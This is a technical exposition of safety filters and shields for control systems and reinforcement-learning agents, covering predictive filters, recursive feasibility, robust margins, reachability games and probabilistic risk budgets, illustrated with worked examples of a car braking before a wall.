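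Hobbs and colleagues ran both versions of the switch on the car, and the two versions behaved almost identically, although the simulating filter had no formula for the edge of the safe set. A larger B takes fewer steps to reach, so the designer can trade the size of B against the length of the simulation. Longer simulations take more computing time, and small errors in the model or the sensors grow along the predicted path. Simulation makes it easier to adapt to a change in the robot's load, because engineers update a parameter instead of recomputing a set. But the induction requires the old run to remain admissible at the next cycle, so an obstacle that appears in the middle of that run breaks the proof.

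A filter can also hold several backups and pass a command if at least one would still work afterwards. Problems arise when separate monitors, each with its own backup, guard against different hazards. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that is about to hit the ground and also about to cross a geofence, the boundary of its permitted area. If the monitors deal with the ground first, the vehicle may cross the geofence. A single filter that looks for a manoeuvre satisfying both limits can avoid this, but it costs more to develop.

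### Optimising the plan

A predictive safety filter has no fixed backup controller for most of the plan. It searches for the plan itself, using the methods of model predictive control, in which a controller repeatedly optimises a short sequence of future inputs and applies only the first. Wabersich and Zeilinger state the problem that the filter solves at each cycle:

minimise ‖u_0 − command‖ over the inputs u_0, …, u_{N−1}

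subject to

- x_0 = the present state, and x_{i+1} = F(x_i, u_i);
- every u_i satisfies the input constraints;
- x_0, …, x_{N−1} satisfy the state constraints;
- x_N is in the terminal set.

The filter applies u_0, discards the rest of the plan and solves the problem again at the next cycle. Only u_0 appears in the quantity the filter minimises. The later inputs serve only to show that the machine can recover after u_0. If some admissible plan begins with the command, the minimum is zero and the command passes unchanged.

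The terminal set plays the same part as B and must be a control-invariant set within the constraint set. Suppose the filter has found a plan u_0, …, u_{N−1} and has applied u_0. If the model is exact, the machine is now at the predicted state x_1. The filter can take the remaining inputs u_1, …, u_{N−1}, which lead to x_N, and append one input that keeps the machine in the terminal set. The result is an admissible plan of length N, so the new problem has at least one solution. Control theorists call this property recursive feasibility. The optimiser will usually find a plan that allows an input closer to the new command, but safety does not depend on that. An admissible but suboptimal plan therefore makes the filter more restrictive without making it unsafe.

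### Why the plan has to end somewhere safe

Without a terminal set, a plan shows only that the system stays safe until the plan ends. For example, a third command of +1 in the comparison below would take the car to x1 = −0.655 with speed 1.3. Even with full braking, the car would then hit the wall after about 0.68 time units. A simulation of six steps of 0.1 ends at 0.6 and finds no violation, so a filter that relied on it would pass the command.

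A terminal set removes this danger but makes a short horizon restrictive. If the car has to be at rest within 11 steps of 0.1, the filter never lets it accelerate beyond speed 1, even when the wall is far away. With 13 steps the limit is 1.2.

Many engineers still leave out the terminal set and rely on a long horizon. *Safety on the Fly* (Knoedler, So and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which this is sound. Its filter simulates a chosen policy from the present state, records the worst constraint value along the run, and uses that value as a control barrier function in a quadratic program. If every run that looks safe reaches its worst value before some fixed time, any horizon longer than that time gives a valid barrier function. A braking car satisfies the condition if its speed is bounded, because its worst moment is when it stops.

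In simulations of a Segway that had to keep its handlebar upright and stay within a stretch of floor, a filter with a 5-second horizon let the machine enter states from which it failed. A 10-second horizon worked, and extending it to 30 seconds made no visible difference to the set of safe states. An engineer can run such a test for one machine and one policy, but it does not prove that the worst moment always falls within the horizon.

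### Three filters at the same state

A single decision shows how these methods differ. Suppose the car starts at x1 = −1 with speed 1 and receives the command +1 in every cycle of 0.1 time units.

A switching filter first tests the state after one cycle of full acceleration, x1 = −0.895 with speed 1.1. Stopping from there takes 0.605 units, so the filter passes the command. The next trial state is x1 = −0.78 with speed 1.2. The car can still stop from there with 0.06 units to spare, so the filter passes the second command too. The third trial state is x1 = −0.655 with speed 1.3. Stopping would take 0.845 units, so the filter rejects the command and brakes fully.

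At that state, where x1 = −0.78 and the speed x2 is 1.2, h = −2·x1 − x2² is 0.12. After one cycle with a constant input u, h is −0.12 − 0.25u − 0.01u². A predictive filter chooses the input closest to +1 that keeps h non-negative after that cycle, so that full braking can still stop the car in time. That input is about −0.49. A barrier filter with α(h) = h requires −2·1.2·(1 + u) + 0.12 ≥ 0, which gives u ≤ −0.95.

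| Filter | Input at x1 = −0.78, speed 1.2 | h after one cycle | Gap to the wall if the car then brakes fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | −1 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Barrier, α(h) = h | −0.95 | 0.108 | 0.054 |
| Predictive, 13 steps or more | −0.49 | 0 | 0 |

The switching filter brakes hardest because it can choose only between the command and the backup. It intervenes as late as possible, but then replaces the command entirely with the backup. The predictive filter can choose any first input and may use up the whole margin in one cycle, after which it must brake fully. The barrier filter could also choose any input between −1 and 1, but its condition limits how fast the margin may shrink, and at h = 0.12 the permitted rate is small. It would not have reached this state by itself, because it would already have cut the command to −0.5 at the starting point.

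The predictive filter's answer depends on its horizon and on when it checks the car's position against the wall. At speed 1.2, a 12-step plan can end at rest only if the car brakes fully from the start, so the filter would return −1. With 11 steps the problem has no solution, and a result of −0.49 requires at least 13 steps. If the filter checks positions only at the end of each cycle, it accepts −0.48, and the car then passes the wall by about a thousandth of a unit between two checks. Hobbs and colleagues consider sampled checks sufficient for most practical purposes, though not strictly a proof. Engineers can close the gap with a finer time step or slightly tighter constraints.

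### Latching and chatter

A switching filter also needs a rule for handing control back. An unlatched filter returns to the command as soon as the command passes the test again. A latched filter keeps the backup in control until a separate release condition is met, such as a fixed time passing, the system reaching a particular configuration, or a human operator assessing the problem.

If the filter in the example latches until the car is at rest, the car stops 0.06 units from the wall after 12 cycles. An unlatched filter passes a single command of +1 on the way, as the least restrictive filter did in the earlier example, and then enters an endless loop near the wall. When the car is at rest at x1 = −0.01, the filter passes one command and then brakes for two cycles, which leaves the car reversing slightly. It then passes another command, which brings the car back to rest at x1 = −0.01. The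 car stays safe, but its input keeps jumping between −1 and 1.

Engineers call this behaviour chatter. It makes passengers uncomfortable, and Hobbs and colleagues also list worn actuators and interrupted on-board equipment among its effects. One remedy is hysteresis, a gap between the condition that triggers the backup and the condition that releases it. Another is to blend the backup input with the command as the machine approaches the edge.

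A more thorough remedy is to put barrier conditions on the simulated backup run. The filter computes how each point of the run would shift if the present state changed slightly. From the inputs that would keep every point within the constraints and the last point in B, it chooses the one closest to the command. This corrects the command gradually without a formula for a large safe set. The method requires a smooth backup controller because the filter has to differentiate the run, and a hard switch or clamp in the controller would make the derivatives unreliable.

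Knoedler and colleagues found another problem with such derivatives, using the same car model. If the car has speed 1.2 and brakes fully, the derivative of its furthest position with respect to speed is 1.2. A simulation with steps of 0.5 finds the furthest position at time 1 instead of 1.2, so it returns a derivative of 1. The error jumps as the speed varies, which can mislead the optimiser. They therefore fit a smooth curve through the simulated points and take its maximum, which is exact for this car.

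Optimising the plan does not rule out chatter either. In *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems*, Didier and Zeilinger (2024) simulated a pendulum whose controller kept pushing it towards its angle limit. The pendulum's speed chattered slightly at the limit. They note that penalising changes in the input can reduce this chatter.

### Bounded disturbances

The proofs so far assume that the machine arrives exactly where the model predicts. A switching filter can drop this assumption by simulating the worst case. For example, the slope from the first section can add or remove up to 0.2 of acceleration. After one command of +1 from the starting point, the car could be at x1 = −0.894 with speed 1.12. With a worst-case braking rate of 0.8, it would need 0.784 units to stop, so the filter passes the command. A second command could bring the car to x1 = −0.779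 with speed 1.22, even if the slope has no effect during that cycle. Stopping would then take 0.93 units, so the robust filter brakes after one command instead of two.

For the car, the worst slope is obvious, but in general the filter has to compute a set that contains every state the machine could reach under the backup controller. The machine also has to stay in B once it gets there, despite the disturbances. Hobbs and colleagues describe how to compute a box around all the reachable states from a single simulation of an auxiliary system with twice as many variables as the machine. The box can be larger than the true set, in which case the filter intervenes earlier than necessary.

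A predictive filter usually tightens its constraints instead. It plans as if there were no disturbances but requires each predicted state to keep a margin from the limits, and the margin grows the further ahead the filter predicts. If nothing corrected the errors, the margins could become very large. In the example, an unexpected acceleration of 0.2 shifts the car by 0.144 units in 1.2 time units, more than twice the gap of 0.06. Robust filters therefore add a feedback controller that steers the machine back towards the planned path.

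Suppose this feedback shrinks any deviation from the plan by a factor ρ in each cycle, while the disturbance adds at most σ. The deviation after i cycles is then at most

m_i = σ·(1 − ρ^i)/(1 − ρ).

With ρ = 0.8 and σ = 0.01, the margins are 0.01, 0.018 and 0.0244 for the first three steps and never exceed 0.05.

These margins let the filter reuse its old plan one cycle later, as the induction requires. The disturbance has moved the machine by up to σ from its predicted position, and after i more cycles of feedback the remaining shift is at most ρ^i·σ. The state that was i + 1 steps ahead is now i steps ahead, so its required margin has dropped from m_{i+1} to m_i. This drop is exactly ρ^i·σ, enough to cover the remaining shift, so the shifted plan still satisfies the tightened constraints. The terminal set needs a similar allowance. A single input must lead back into the set from any state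 the machine could reach, because of the disturbance, instead of the planned end point.

*Robust Predictive Output-Feedback Safety Filter for Uncertain Nonlinear Control Systems* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2022) extends this approach to machines whose sensors are noisy and do not measure every state variable. An observer, a program that estimates the state from the measurements, gives the filter this estimate and a bound on its error. The bound follows the same kind of recursion, in which the old error shrinks by a factor and the noise adds a limited amount. The filter can update the bound from the noise limit alone or also use the latest measurement. Brunke and colleagues prove that the constraints hold despite the disturbances and demonstrate the method on a simulated mass with a spring and a damper.

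Before the machine runs, the engineer has to find the functions that prove these shrinkage rates. For smooth dynamics and quadratic functions, a standard type of convex optimisation can find them. Robustness therefore requires some design work and a smaller operating region, but it adds little computing at runtime because the error bounds are single numbers.

Knoedler and colleagues avoid the design work by sampling. Their robust filter simulates the policy under many random disturbance sequences and uses the worst result. The approach is based partly on the idea that extreme values are often the worst. On a small quadcopter with a 5-second horizon and 64 samples, the filter ran 100 times a second on a laptop. It avoided the obstacle on all six test paths, while the version that assumed a perfect model always collided. In simulated racing with a one-fifth-scale vehicle, adding the filter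 lowered the controller's crash rate from 0.80 to 0.09. The remaining crashes are consistent with the method's limits, because a finite sample may miss the worst disturbance.

### Backup controllers that nobody has verified

Hobbs and colleagues describe two schools of thought on whether the backup controller must be simple enough to verify. One puts most of the verification effort into the backup, the monitor and the switch, as a way to certify machines with complex main controllers. The other makes no assumptions about the backup.

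The second approach works because the filter checks the backup's plan before relying on it. The backup controller, which may be a neural network or a slow optimiser, proposes a recovery trajectory from the trial state. The monitor checks that the trajectory satisfies every constraint and ends in B. If it does, the filter stores the trajectory and passes the command. If the check fails or the backup proposes nothing, the filter follows the last trajectory it stored. A poor backup therefore causes unnecessary interventions but no constraint violations. The same rule applies when a predictive filter's optimiser runs out of time, because the rest of the previous plan is still admissible.

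In one example from Hobbs and colleagues, a simulated spacecraft has to stay at least half a kilometre from another in both directions of the orbital plane. The backup solves an optimisation problem to find a path to an orbit that stays clear of the other craft without thrust. If it finds a path from the trial state, the filter passes the command.

Under this arrangement, the proof depends on the monitor, the model and the controller that holds the machine inside B, so engineers must still verify all three. It also depends on the machine following the stored trajectory. Inputs computed a second ago do not react to wind, so on a real machine the stored plan needs the feedback and margins described above.

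### Computing time

The switching filters need one simulation per cycle, and a laptop can run many in a few milliseconds. A predictive filter has to solve an optimisation problem that may be nonlinear and have several local solutions. Knoedler and colleagues say its computing time typically grows with the cube of the horizon, so doubling the horizon multiplies the time by about eight. In their own filter, a longer horizon lengthens only the simulation, and the final quadratic program stays the same size.

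Didier and Zeilinger timed a predictive filter on a simulated miniature race car with five state variables, nine obstacles and a horizon of 50 steps. The filter, which uses the recovery mechanism described below, solves two optimisation problems per cycle. This took 500 milliseconds on average, 25 times the 20 milliseconds between the controller's commands.

One filter replaces the long horizon with a neural network trained to predict the outcome of the optimisation, so it has to look only one step ahead. Checking a safe command then took 0.26 milliseconds. Correcting an unsafe one took 37 milliseconds on average, which is 13 times faster than before but still longer than the 20-millisecond cycle. Safety depends on these corrections, so the filter would need a faster solver or computer before it could run on the real car. For a pendulum with two state variables, a 10-step horizon and a 100-millisecond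 cycle, even the full method took only 21 milliseconds.

### When no plan exists

Suppose that an unexpected push leaves the car at x1 = −0.78 with speed 1.3 instead of 1.2. It now needs 0.845 units to stop but has only 0.78, so no recovery plan exists. A switching filter still returns an input, because it applies the backup whenever the test fails. Here that input is full braking, which reduces the speed at impact to about 0.36. A predictive filter's problem has no solution, so the filter returns no input unless the designer has provided for this case.

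These filters usually soften the state constraints with slack variables, as barrier filters do, but use one for each step of the plan. The filter first finds the plan with the smallest total slack, then solves its normal problem with the limits relaxed by those amounts. The input constraints stay hard because the brakes cannot exceed their physical limit. If a plan without violations exists, all the slacks are zero and the filter behaves as it would without them.

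Softening the constraints guarantees an output, but Wabersich and Zeilinger point out that it does not guarantee recovery. Suppose the best plan violates a constraint three steps ahead. At the next cycle, the shifted plan has the same violation two steps ahead and the same total slack. The optimiser may then select a different plan with an equal violation further in the future, because nothing in the problem forces the total slack to fall.

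Their remedy changes two parts of the problem. Write the state constraint as c(x) ≤ 0, so that c = x1 for the car. The filter now requires

c(x_i) ≤ −Δ_i + s_i,

where s_i is the slack at step i and the margins Δ_i start at zero and grow with each step. These margins serve recovery, not robustness, and can be very small. The second change is a control barrier function for the terminal set, with a slack s_N that measures how far the end of the plan is from that set. The smallest achievable value of

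a·s_N + ‖s_0‖ + … + ‖s_{N−1}‖

is the predictive control barrier function, where a is a large constant. Unlike h for the car, it is zero on the safe set and positive outside.

The growing margins make the total fall. With Δ_i = 0.005·i, a predicted violation of 0.01 three steps ahead needs a slack of 0.025. One cycle later the same state is two steps ahead and needs only 0.020, then 0.015, and so on until the machine has passed it. A plan that postponed the violation would need more slack, so the filter would not choose it. If the plan does not reach the terminal set, the terminal barrier function guarantees that some input brings the plan's end closer to the set. This input can add a new violation near the end of the plan, so the designer chooses a value of a large enough for the gain to outweigh the violation. The total therefore decreases whenever it is positive, and the machine converges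 to the safe set. Because of the margins, that set is slightly smaller than the one in which the original filter works.

The proof covers machines that start within a certain region around the safe set and meet no further disturbances. It doesn't bound how large the violation becomes on the way back. It also helps only with limits that a machine can cross and return from, such as the edge of a car's lane, and not with violations that can't be undone, such as hitting a wall.

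Wabersich and Zeilinger tested the method on a simulated car that had to stay within two metres of the centre line. They started it from the extreme points of the recovery region, outside the permitted states, and every run returned to the safe set. Ordinary soft constraints can also work in practice. In Didier and Zeilinger's pendulum test, which began at more than three times the permitted speed, a filter with these constraints recovered just as well when the penalty on slack was large, but did not return to the permitted range when the penalty was small.

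Didier and Zeilinger also prove that if disturbances continue, or if the filter uses an approximation of the predictive barrier function, such as their neural network, the machine converges to a neighbourhood of the safe set and stays there. This holds provided that the approximation errors and disturbances are small enough to keep the machine within the recovery region. The neighbourhood grows with the errors and disturbances, so the machine may remain slightly outside its limits.

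## Proofs for shields

An algorithm usually computes a shield's table of safe actions in advance, so at runtime the shield only looks up the current state. The algorithm solves a finite version of the reachability game. It works backwards from failure, but labels each state safe or unsafe instead of assigning it a value.

### From a requirement to a game

A car moves along a row of cells toward a wall. Its distance from the wall, d, and its speed, v, are whole numbers, and its top speed is 4. At each step, the car can accelerate, which raises v by one, hold, which leaves v unchanged, or brake, which lowers v by one or leaves it at zero. Then d falls by the new speed. The car crashes if d drops below 0.

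The designer writes the requirement in linear temporal logic, which adds time operators to statements that are true or false at each step. G means "at every step from now on", X means "at the next step" and F means "now or at some later step". The car's requirement is G(d ≥ 0). This is a safety property because every violation becomes irreversible after finitely many steps, in this case at the first step with d < 0.

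A program translates the formula into an automaton, a finite set of states with rules for moving between them as events occur. The automaton moves to an error state as soon as the events so far violate the formula. For G(d ≥ 0), it needs only one other state.

The designer also supplies an abstraction of the environment, a finite model of what the agent can observe after each action. It needs no probabilities or rewards, but it must include everything the real environment can do. It may also include things that never happen. The algorithm then forms the product of the abstraction and the automaton, in which each state pairs one state from each.

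The agent and the environment play a safety game on the product. The agent chooses actions, the environment chooses among the outcomes that the abstraction permits, and the agent wins if the play never reaches an error state.

### Working back from the crash

The algorithm first marks the error states as losing. It then marks every state in which each action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until no new states are marked. The unmarked states form the winning region. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the computing time grows linearly with the size of the game.

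For the car, braking is always the safest action, so a state is losing if braking leads to a losing state. The first round marks the states in which the car crashes on the next step even if it brakes, such as d = 0 with v = 2. The second round adds d = 2 with v = 3, because braking from there leads to d = 0 with v = 2. It also adds d = 3 and d = 4 with v = 4. The third round adds d = 5 with v = 4, and the fourth adds nothing.

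A formula gives the same result. A car that brakes at every step covers (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 1 = v(v − 1)/2 more cells, so a state is safe when d ≥ v(v − 1)/2.

The shield keeps an action if all its outcomes are in the winning region. At d = 3 with v = 2, the three actions compare as follows:

| Action | New speed | New distance | Distance needed to stop | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 3 | 0 | 3 | removes it |
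| Hold | 2 | 1 | 1 | keeps it |
| Brake | 1 | 2 | 0 | keeps it |

Accelerating would put the car in the last cell before the wall at speed 3, and it would crash on the next step even if it braked.

So far, each action has had only one possible outcome. Now suppose the road may be icy, so that a moving car can slide one extra cell in any step. A car at speed 2 then needs 2 cells to stop instead of 1. Holding at d = 3 leads to d = 1 or d = 0 at speed 2, and both are too close, so the shield removes hold as well. Braking leads to d = 2 or d = 1 at speed 1, and the car can stop from either. The result doesn't depend on how often the car slips.

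### What the proof covers

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield is correct and that it interferes as little as possible. Correctness follows by induction. If the current state is in the winning region, at least one action is available, and every available action leads to a state in the region. The agent therefore never runs out of actions and never violates the requirement, whichever available actions it chooses.

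Minimal interference means that the shield removes an action only if, in some environment consistent with both the abstraction and everything observed so far, taking that action creates a chance of violation that no later behaviour can eliminate. This makes the shield the most permissive one for that abstraction, though a more accurate abstraction might permit more. For example, if the abstraction includes ice, the shield removes hold at d = 3 even on a dry road.

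The proof assumes that the car starts in the winning region, that the shield observes the state correctly, and that the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. If the environment does something the abstraction rules out, the agent counts as having won the game, because the shield is only required to work in environments that fit the model. So if ice carried the car two extra cells, the guarantee would end at that step, and the shield might allow any action afterwards. Designers can add a fallback for such cases, such as braking or landing.

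If the starting state is outside the winning region, no shield exists for that state. The designer then has to relax the requirement or show that the environment is less hostile than modeled.

### Pre-shields and post-shields

When d = 3, v = 2 and there is no ice, a pre-shield lets the agent choose only hold or brake, while a post-shield passes either of those actions unchanged and replaces accelerate with one of them.

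Pre-shields and post-shields both prevent the crash, but they can produce different actions when the agent would rather accelerate. With a pre-shield, the agent takes its second preference. In the basic post-shield of Alshiekh and colleagues, the shield substitutes an arbitrary safe action that the designer fixed in advance. If that action is brake, the car slows down even though holding its speed was safe. They therefore suggest that the agent send a ranking, such as "accelerate, hold, brake", from which the shield takes the first safe action.

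When actions are numerical inputs, a post-shield can choose the safe input nearest to the command, as safety filters do. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) use this rule in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, but note that it may not give the best long-term result. They call choosing the best replacement an open problem.

A pre-shield needs an agent that can accept a list of actions, which special versions of several common learning algorithms can do. A post-shield also works with a finished policy that has no information about the shield. If the agent is still learning, the designer must decide whether a replaced action earns a penalty or the reward that followed the replacement. Alshiekh and colleagues note that the shield must stay on after training in either case, because the learned policy may still choose unsafe actions.

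### Memory and deadlines

Some requirements depend on what happened earlier, such as the three-second valve rule from the first section. It comes from an example by Alshiekh and colleagues, in which a 100-litre water tank must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. The rule limits wear on the valve and covers closing as well as opening. With steps of one second, the part for closing is

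G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)).

If the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must stay closed for the two steps after that. The automaton needs extra states to record how recently the valve switched, and its product with the tank model has 602 states.

The resulting shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. An open valve could add 6 litres before the agent may close it again, so opening it at 94 litres could fill the tank. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because closing it at 3 could empty the tank. Solving the game produced these limits, which the requirement does not state.

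Deadlines work in a similar way. Suppose the grid car starts at rest at d = 3, without ice, and has to reach d = 0 within five steps. The quickest safe way is to accelerate once and hold twice, which takes three steps. The automaton counts the steps, and the shield lets the car wait for two steps, then removes every action except accelerate. The counter can multiply the number of states by up to six, and a longer deadline can make the game much larger.

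### Why "eventually" is harder

Without the deadline, the requirement becomes F(d = 0), meaning that the car reaches the wall cell at some point. A car that has waited a thousand steps has not violated this requirement, because it may still set off. This is a liveness property, a requirement that no finite sequence of events can violate.

Safety requirements have a single most permissive solution, but as Corsi and colleagues note, liveness requirements generally do not. Suppose a car must eventually reach its goal. A shield that only keeps the goal reachable would let the car wait forever. A shield that makes the car set off after 100 steps would ensure arrival, but one that lets it wait 101 steps would too, and is more permissive. For every such shield there is a more permissive one, and a shield that allowed everything any of them allows would again let the car wait forever. Whatever moment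 the designer picks for intervening may be too early, since the agent might have met the requirement unaided.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes two ways around this. In the first, the designer assumes that the agent sometimes acts at random and so will eventually try every action the shield allows. The shield then only has to block states from which the goal is out of reach, such as when a drone has too little battery to arrive. But the guarantee then depends on the agent, whereas an ordinary shield works with any agent. In the second, the designer assigns penalties to violating the requirement and to interfering, and the shield intervenes when doing so carries the lower penalty.

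### Shields that allow a small risk

Ordinary shields remove any action that could lead to a violation, even if the chance is one in a million. If every action carries some risk, the winning region is empty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposed shields that use the probabilities in a Markov decision process.

The calculation replaces the worst outcome with an average over outcomes. Let R_k(s) be the lowest achievable probability of a violation within k steps from state s, and let Q_k(s, a) be the same probability when the first action is a. Then

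R_0(s) = 1 if s is a bad state, and 0 otherwise

Q_k(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a)·R_{k−1}(s′), summed over the next states s′

R_k(s) = 1 if s is a bad state, and the minimum of Q_k(s, a) over all actions a otherwise.

The shield allows action a in state s if the risk Q_k(s, a) is at most a threshold. Suppose that in each step ice carries a moving car one extra cell with probability 0.1. If the car holds its speed at d = 3 with v = 2, it reaches d = 0 with probability 0.1, and a crash is then certain. Otherwise it reaches d = 1, where even braking carries a risk of 0.1. The risk of holding is therefore 0.1 + 0.9·0.1 = 0.19, while accelerating has a risk of 1 and braking a risk of 0. The shield allows the car to hold its speed if the threshold is 0.2, but not if it is 0.1.

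These shields usually look only a fixed number of steps ahead. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) explains that over unlimited time, even a tiny risk per step adds up to near certainty, and modelling errors also accumulate.

A shorter horizon also lets designers compute the shield while the system runs. Könighofer and colleagues did this for a two-player version of the game Snake. While the agent's snake moved along one corridor, the program calculated the risk of every choice at the next junction. Looking 17 steps ahead took less than a second at worst, and looking 20 steps ahead took up to about 3 seconds. The time grows exponentially with the horizon, and at close to 30 steps the slowest calculations took minutes. In a similar earlier study, computing a complete shield in advance took about six hours for 10 steps.

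A fixed threshold can leave the agent with no allowed action, because a risk the shield allowed may turn out badly and lead to a state where every action exceeds the threshold. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) handles this by allowing the action closest to the threshold and any others within a set range of it. Könighofer and colleagues instead compare each action with the safest one available. With their setting at 0.5, for example, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest. The safest action is then always allowed, but if its risk is zero, as with braking on the ice, the shield removes every action that carries any risk.

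### How small risks add up

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a junction four times a day. A shortcut there has an 8 per cent chance of damaging the robot, and a detour has none. The shield's threshold is 10 per cent.

At the first junction, the lowest achievable risk after choosing the shortcut is 8 per cent, because the robot could take the detour on every later trip, so the shield allows the shortcut. If the robot gets through, the calculation at the next junction is the same, and the shield allows the shortcut again. A robot that takes the shortcut all four times suffers damage with probability 1 − 0.92⁴, or about 28 per cent.

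Each calculation is correct, but it assumes the agent will behave as safely as possible from then on, and nothing forces it to. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that such shields ignore past risk to keep the computation manageable.

One remedy is to lower the per-step threshold until the whole run is safe enough. *Safe Networked Robotics with Probabilistic Verification* (2023) shows that a suitable threshold exists for any target that the safest policy can meet. For four equally risky steps and a total limit of 10 per cent, the threshold would be about 2.6 per cent. The robot could then never take the shortcut, even though taking it once would be within the total limit.

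### Counting the risk already taken

A permissive policy allows a set of actions chosen so that the total risk stays below the limit whichever of them the agent takes. A policy with memory can let the robot take the shortcut once and then block it. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* objects that permissive policies tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and that they restrict an agent because of dangers it has already survived. By the robot's second trip, the 8 per cent risk from the first can no longer do any harm. But a limit on the whole run has to be guaranteed in advance, so the policy has to count every risk, including those the robot turns out to survive.

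*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) counts risk exactly by adding the remaining risk budget to the state. At each step, the agent chooses an action and a budget for each possible next state. The average of these new budgets, weighted by the states' probabilities, must not exceed the current budget. No budget may be smaller than the lowest achievable risk in its state, and a state in which the robot is damaged has a budget of 1.

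The delivery robot starts with a budget of 0.10. If it takes the shortcut, its budget q′ after a safe passage must satisfy

0.08·1 + 0.92·q′ ≤ 0.10,

so q′ is at most about 0.022. This is less than 0.08, so the shield blocks a second certain use. The robot could still decide by lot, taking the shortcut with a probability of about 27 per cent and then never again. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy which keeps to the budget rules meets the overall limit, during training and afterwards. They also show that the best policy under these rules comes close to the best safe policy for the original problem.

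This method adds a continuous variable to every state, and the agent must learn how to use its budget as well as how to act. The usual algorithm for computing the lowest risks must also change, because its estimates approach them from below and the proof requires estimates that are never too low.

### The limits of any probabilistic shield

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, prove that no shield can both enforce a limit on total risk and leave every safe policy unchanged. For example, suppose an agent enters room A or room B with equal probability, each room has a safe exit and an exit that always leads to failure, and the limit is 50 per cent. A policy that takes the bad exit in only one of the rooms fails half the time, which is just within the limit, while a policy that takes it in both always fails. When the agent heads for the bad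 exit in room A, the shield cannot observe what it would have done in room B. The shield must therefore either allow the bad exit in both rooms, which lets the unsafe policy fail every time, or block it in at least one, which changes a safe policy.

The budget method avoids the problem because the agent has to divide its budget between the rooms in advance. Heck and colleagues instead let the shield set this division. They start from a shield that allows only the safest actions, and add choices from a log of the agent's behaviour as long as the total risk stays within the limit. They add choices only between runs. If the shield could change during a run, it would allow the bad exit in room A on runs that go there and the bad exit in room B on the others, so the agent would always fail.

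In a simulated drone delivery task with a 20 per cent limit on crash risk, an agent that ignored safety crashed with probability 24 per cent. A per-step shield allowed all the agent's actions, so the risk stayed at 24 per cent. An ordinary shield reduced the risk to zero but allowed only 21 per cent of the actions. The shield built from logs allowed 66 per cent and brought the risk to exactly 20 per cent.

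A cautious agent had a risk of only 1.4 per cent without a shield. The per-step shield again allowed all the agent's actions, which was safe in this case, while the shield built from logs allowed about 86 per cent of them.

Shields that record the agent's history also need more computing resources. Heck and colleagues' shields used up to about 430 megabytes, compared with about 10 for an ordinary shield, and the versions that grew between runs answered 700 to 1,800 queries per second instead of more than 2,000. Finding the best permissive policy according to an overall score is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on all large problems.

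### Uncertain probabilities

In practice, engineers have to estimate probabilities from data. If the robot's shortcut caused damage on 8 of 100 test runs, the true risk could plausibly be between about 4 and 15 per cent. If it caused damage on 80 of 1,000 runs, the range narrows to between 6 and just under 10 per cent.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) applies the budget rule to the worst probabilities in such a range. With a limit of 10 per cent, 100 test runs would be too few to let the robot always take the shortcut, but 1,000 would be enough. The paper proves that the shield allows exactly those policies that are safe for every set of probabilities in the range. If the range contains the true values with, say, 95 per cent confidence, the limit on risk holds with the same confidence. The paper's experiments show that shields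 based on single estimates can break the limit.

Risks can still accumulate when a shield uses worst-case probabilities. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* also uses probability ranges, but it evaluates each action without counting past risk.

*ProSh* (2025) uses no model and measures risk with a learned estimate of how dangerous each action is. Its guarantee depends on how accurate that estimate is, and its theory focuses on deterministic environments.

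### Partial observability

If the shield cannot observe the exact state, it can allow only actions that are safe in every state that fits the observations. Suppose a sensor reports only that the grid car is 2 or 3 cells from the wall, at speed 2 and without ice. Holding is safe at d = 3 but not at d = 2, so the shield can allow only braking.

When a shield can't tell which of several states the robot is in, it needs an action that is safe in all of them. Such an action may not exist, even if each state has a safe action of its own. For example, a robot may have to choose between two lanes without knowing which one is blocked. The shield has to act before the robot gets into this position, so it must solve the game over sets of possible states. A model with n states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 such sets.

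When the model also includes probabilities, finding the best policy can be undecidable, meaning no algorithm solves every case. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that researchers can still build shields for non-trivial examples if they accept that the shield will block some safe actions.

### Continuous systems

A shield for a real car can use a grid of positions and speeds like the one in the first section. For each cell and input, the model must include every cell the car could reach from any point in the starting cell under any permitted disturbance. A shield that wins the game on this model also protects the real car.

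Using a grid makes the algorithm reject some safe states. In the continuous model from the earlier sections, a car 2 units from the wall at speed 2 can just stop in time. Any cell with this state in its interior also contains states with slightly higher speeds, from which the car cannot stop in time, so the algorithm marks the whole cell as losing. Smaller cells exclude less of the safe set but make the game larger. For a simulated robot with three state variables, Corsi and colleagues needed about 3 minutes for a coarse grid and 19 minutes for one with cells about 40 per cent shorter on each side.

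Another approach, described in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024), keeps the numbers and changes the logic so that the requirement can include comparisons such as x < 10. In the paper's example, if the input x is below 10, the next output y must be greater than 9. If x is 10 or more, the current y must not exceed x. Suppose the input is 5 and then 10, and the agent responds to the second input with y = 11. The shield changes y to 10, the only whole number that satisfies both rules.

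To build such a shield, the algorithm replaces each comparison with a true-or-false statement and adds a formula describing which combinations are possible. It can then solve an ordinary game and translate the answer back into numbers. A small change can make a requirement impossible to meet. If y had to be greater than 10 instead of 9, the same two inputs would leave no permitted output, and no shield would exist.

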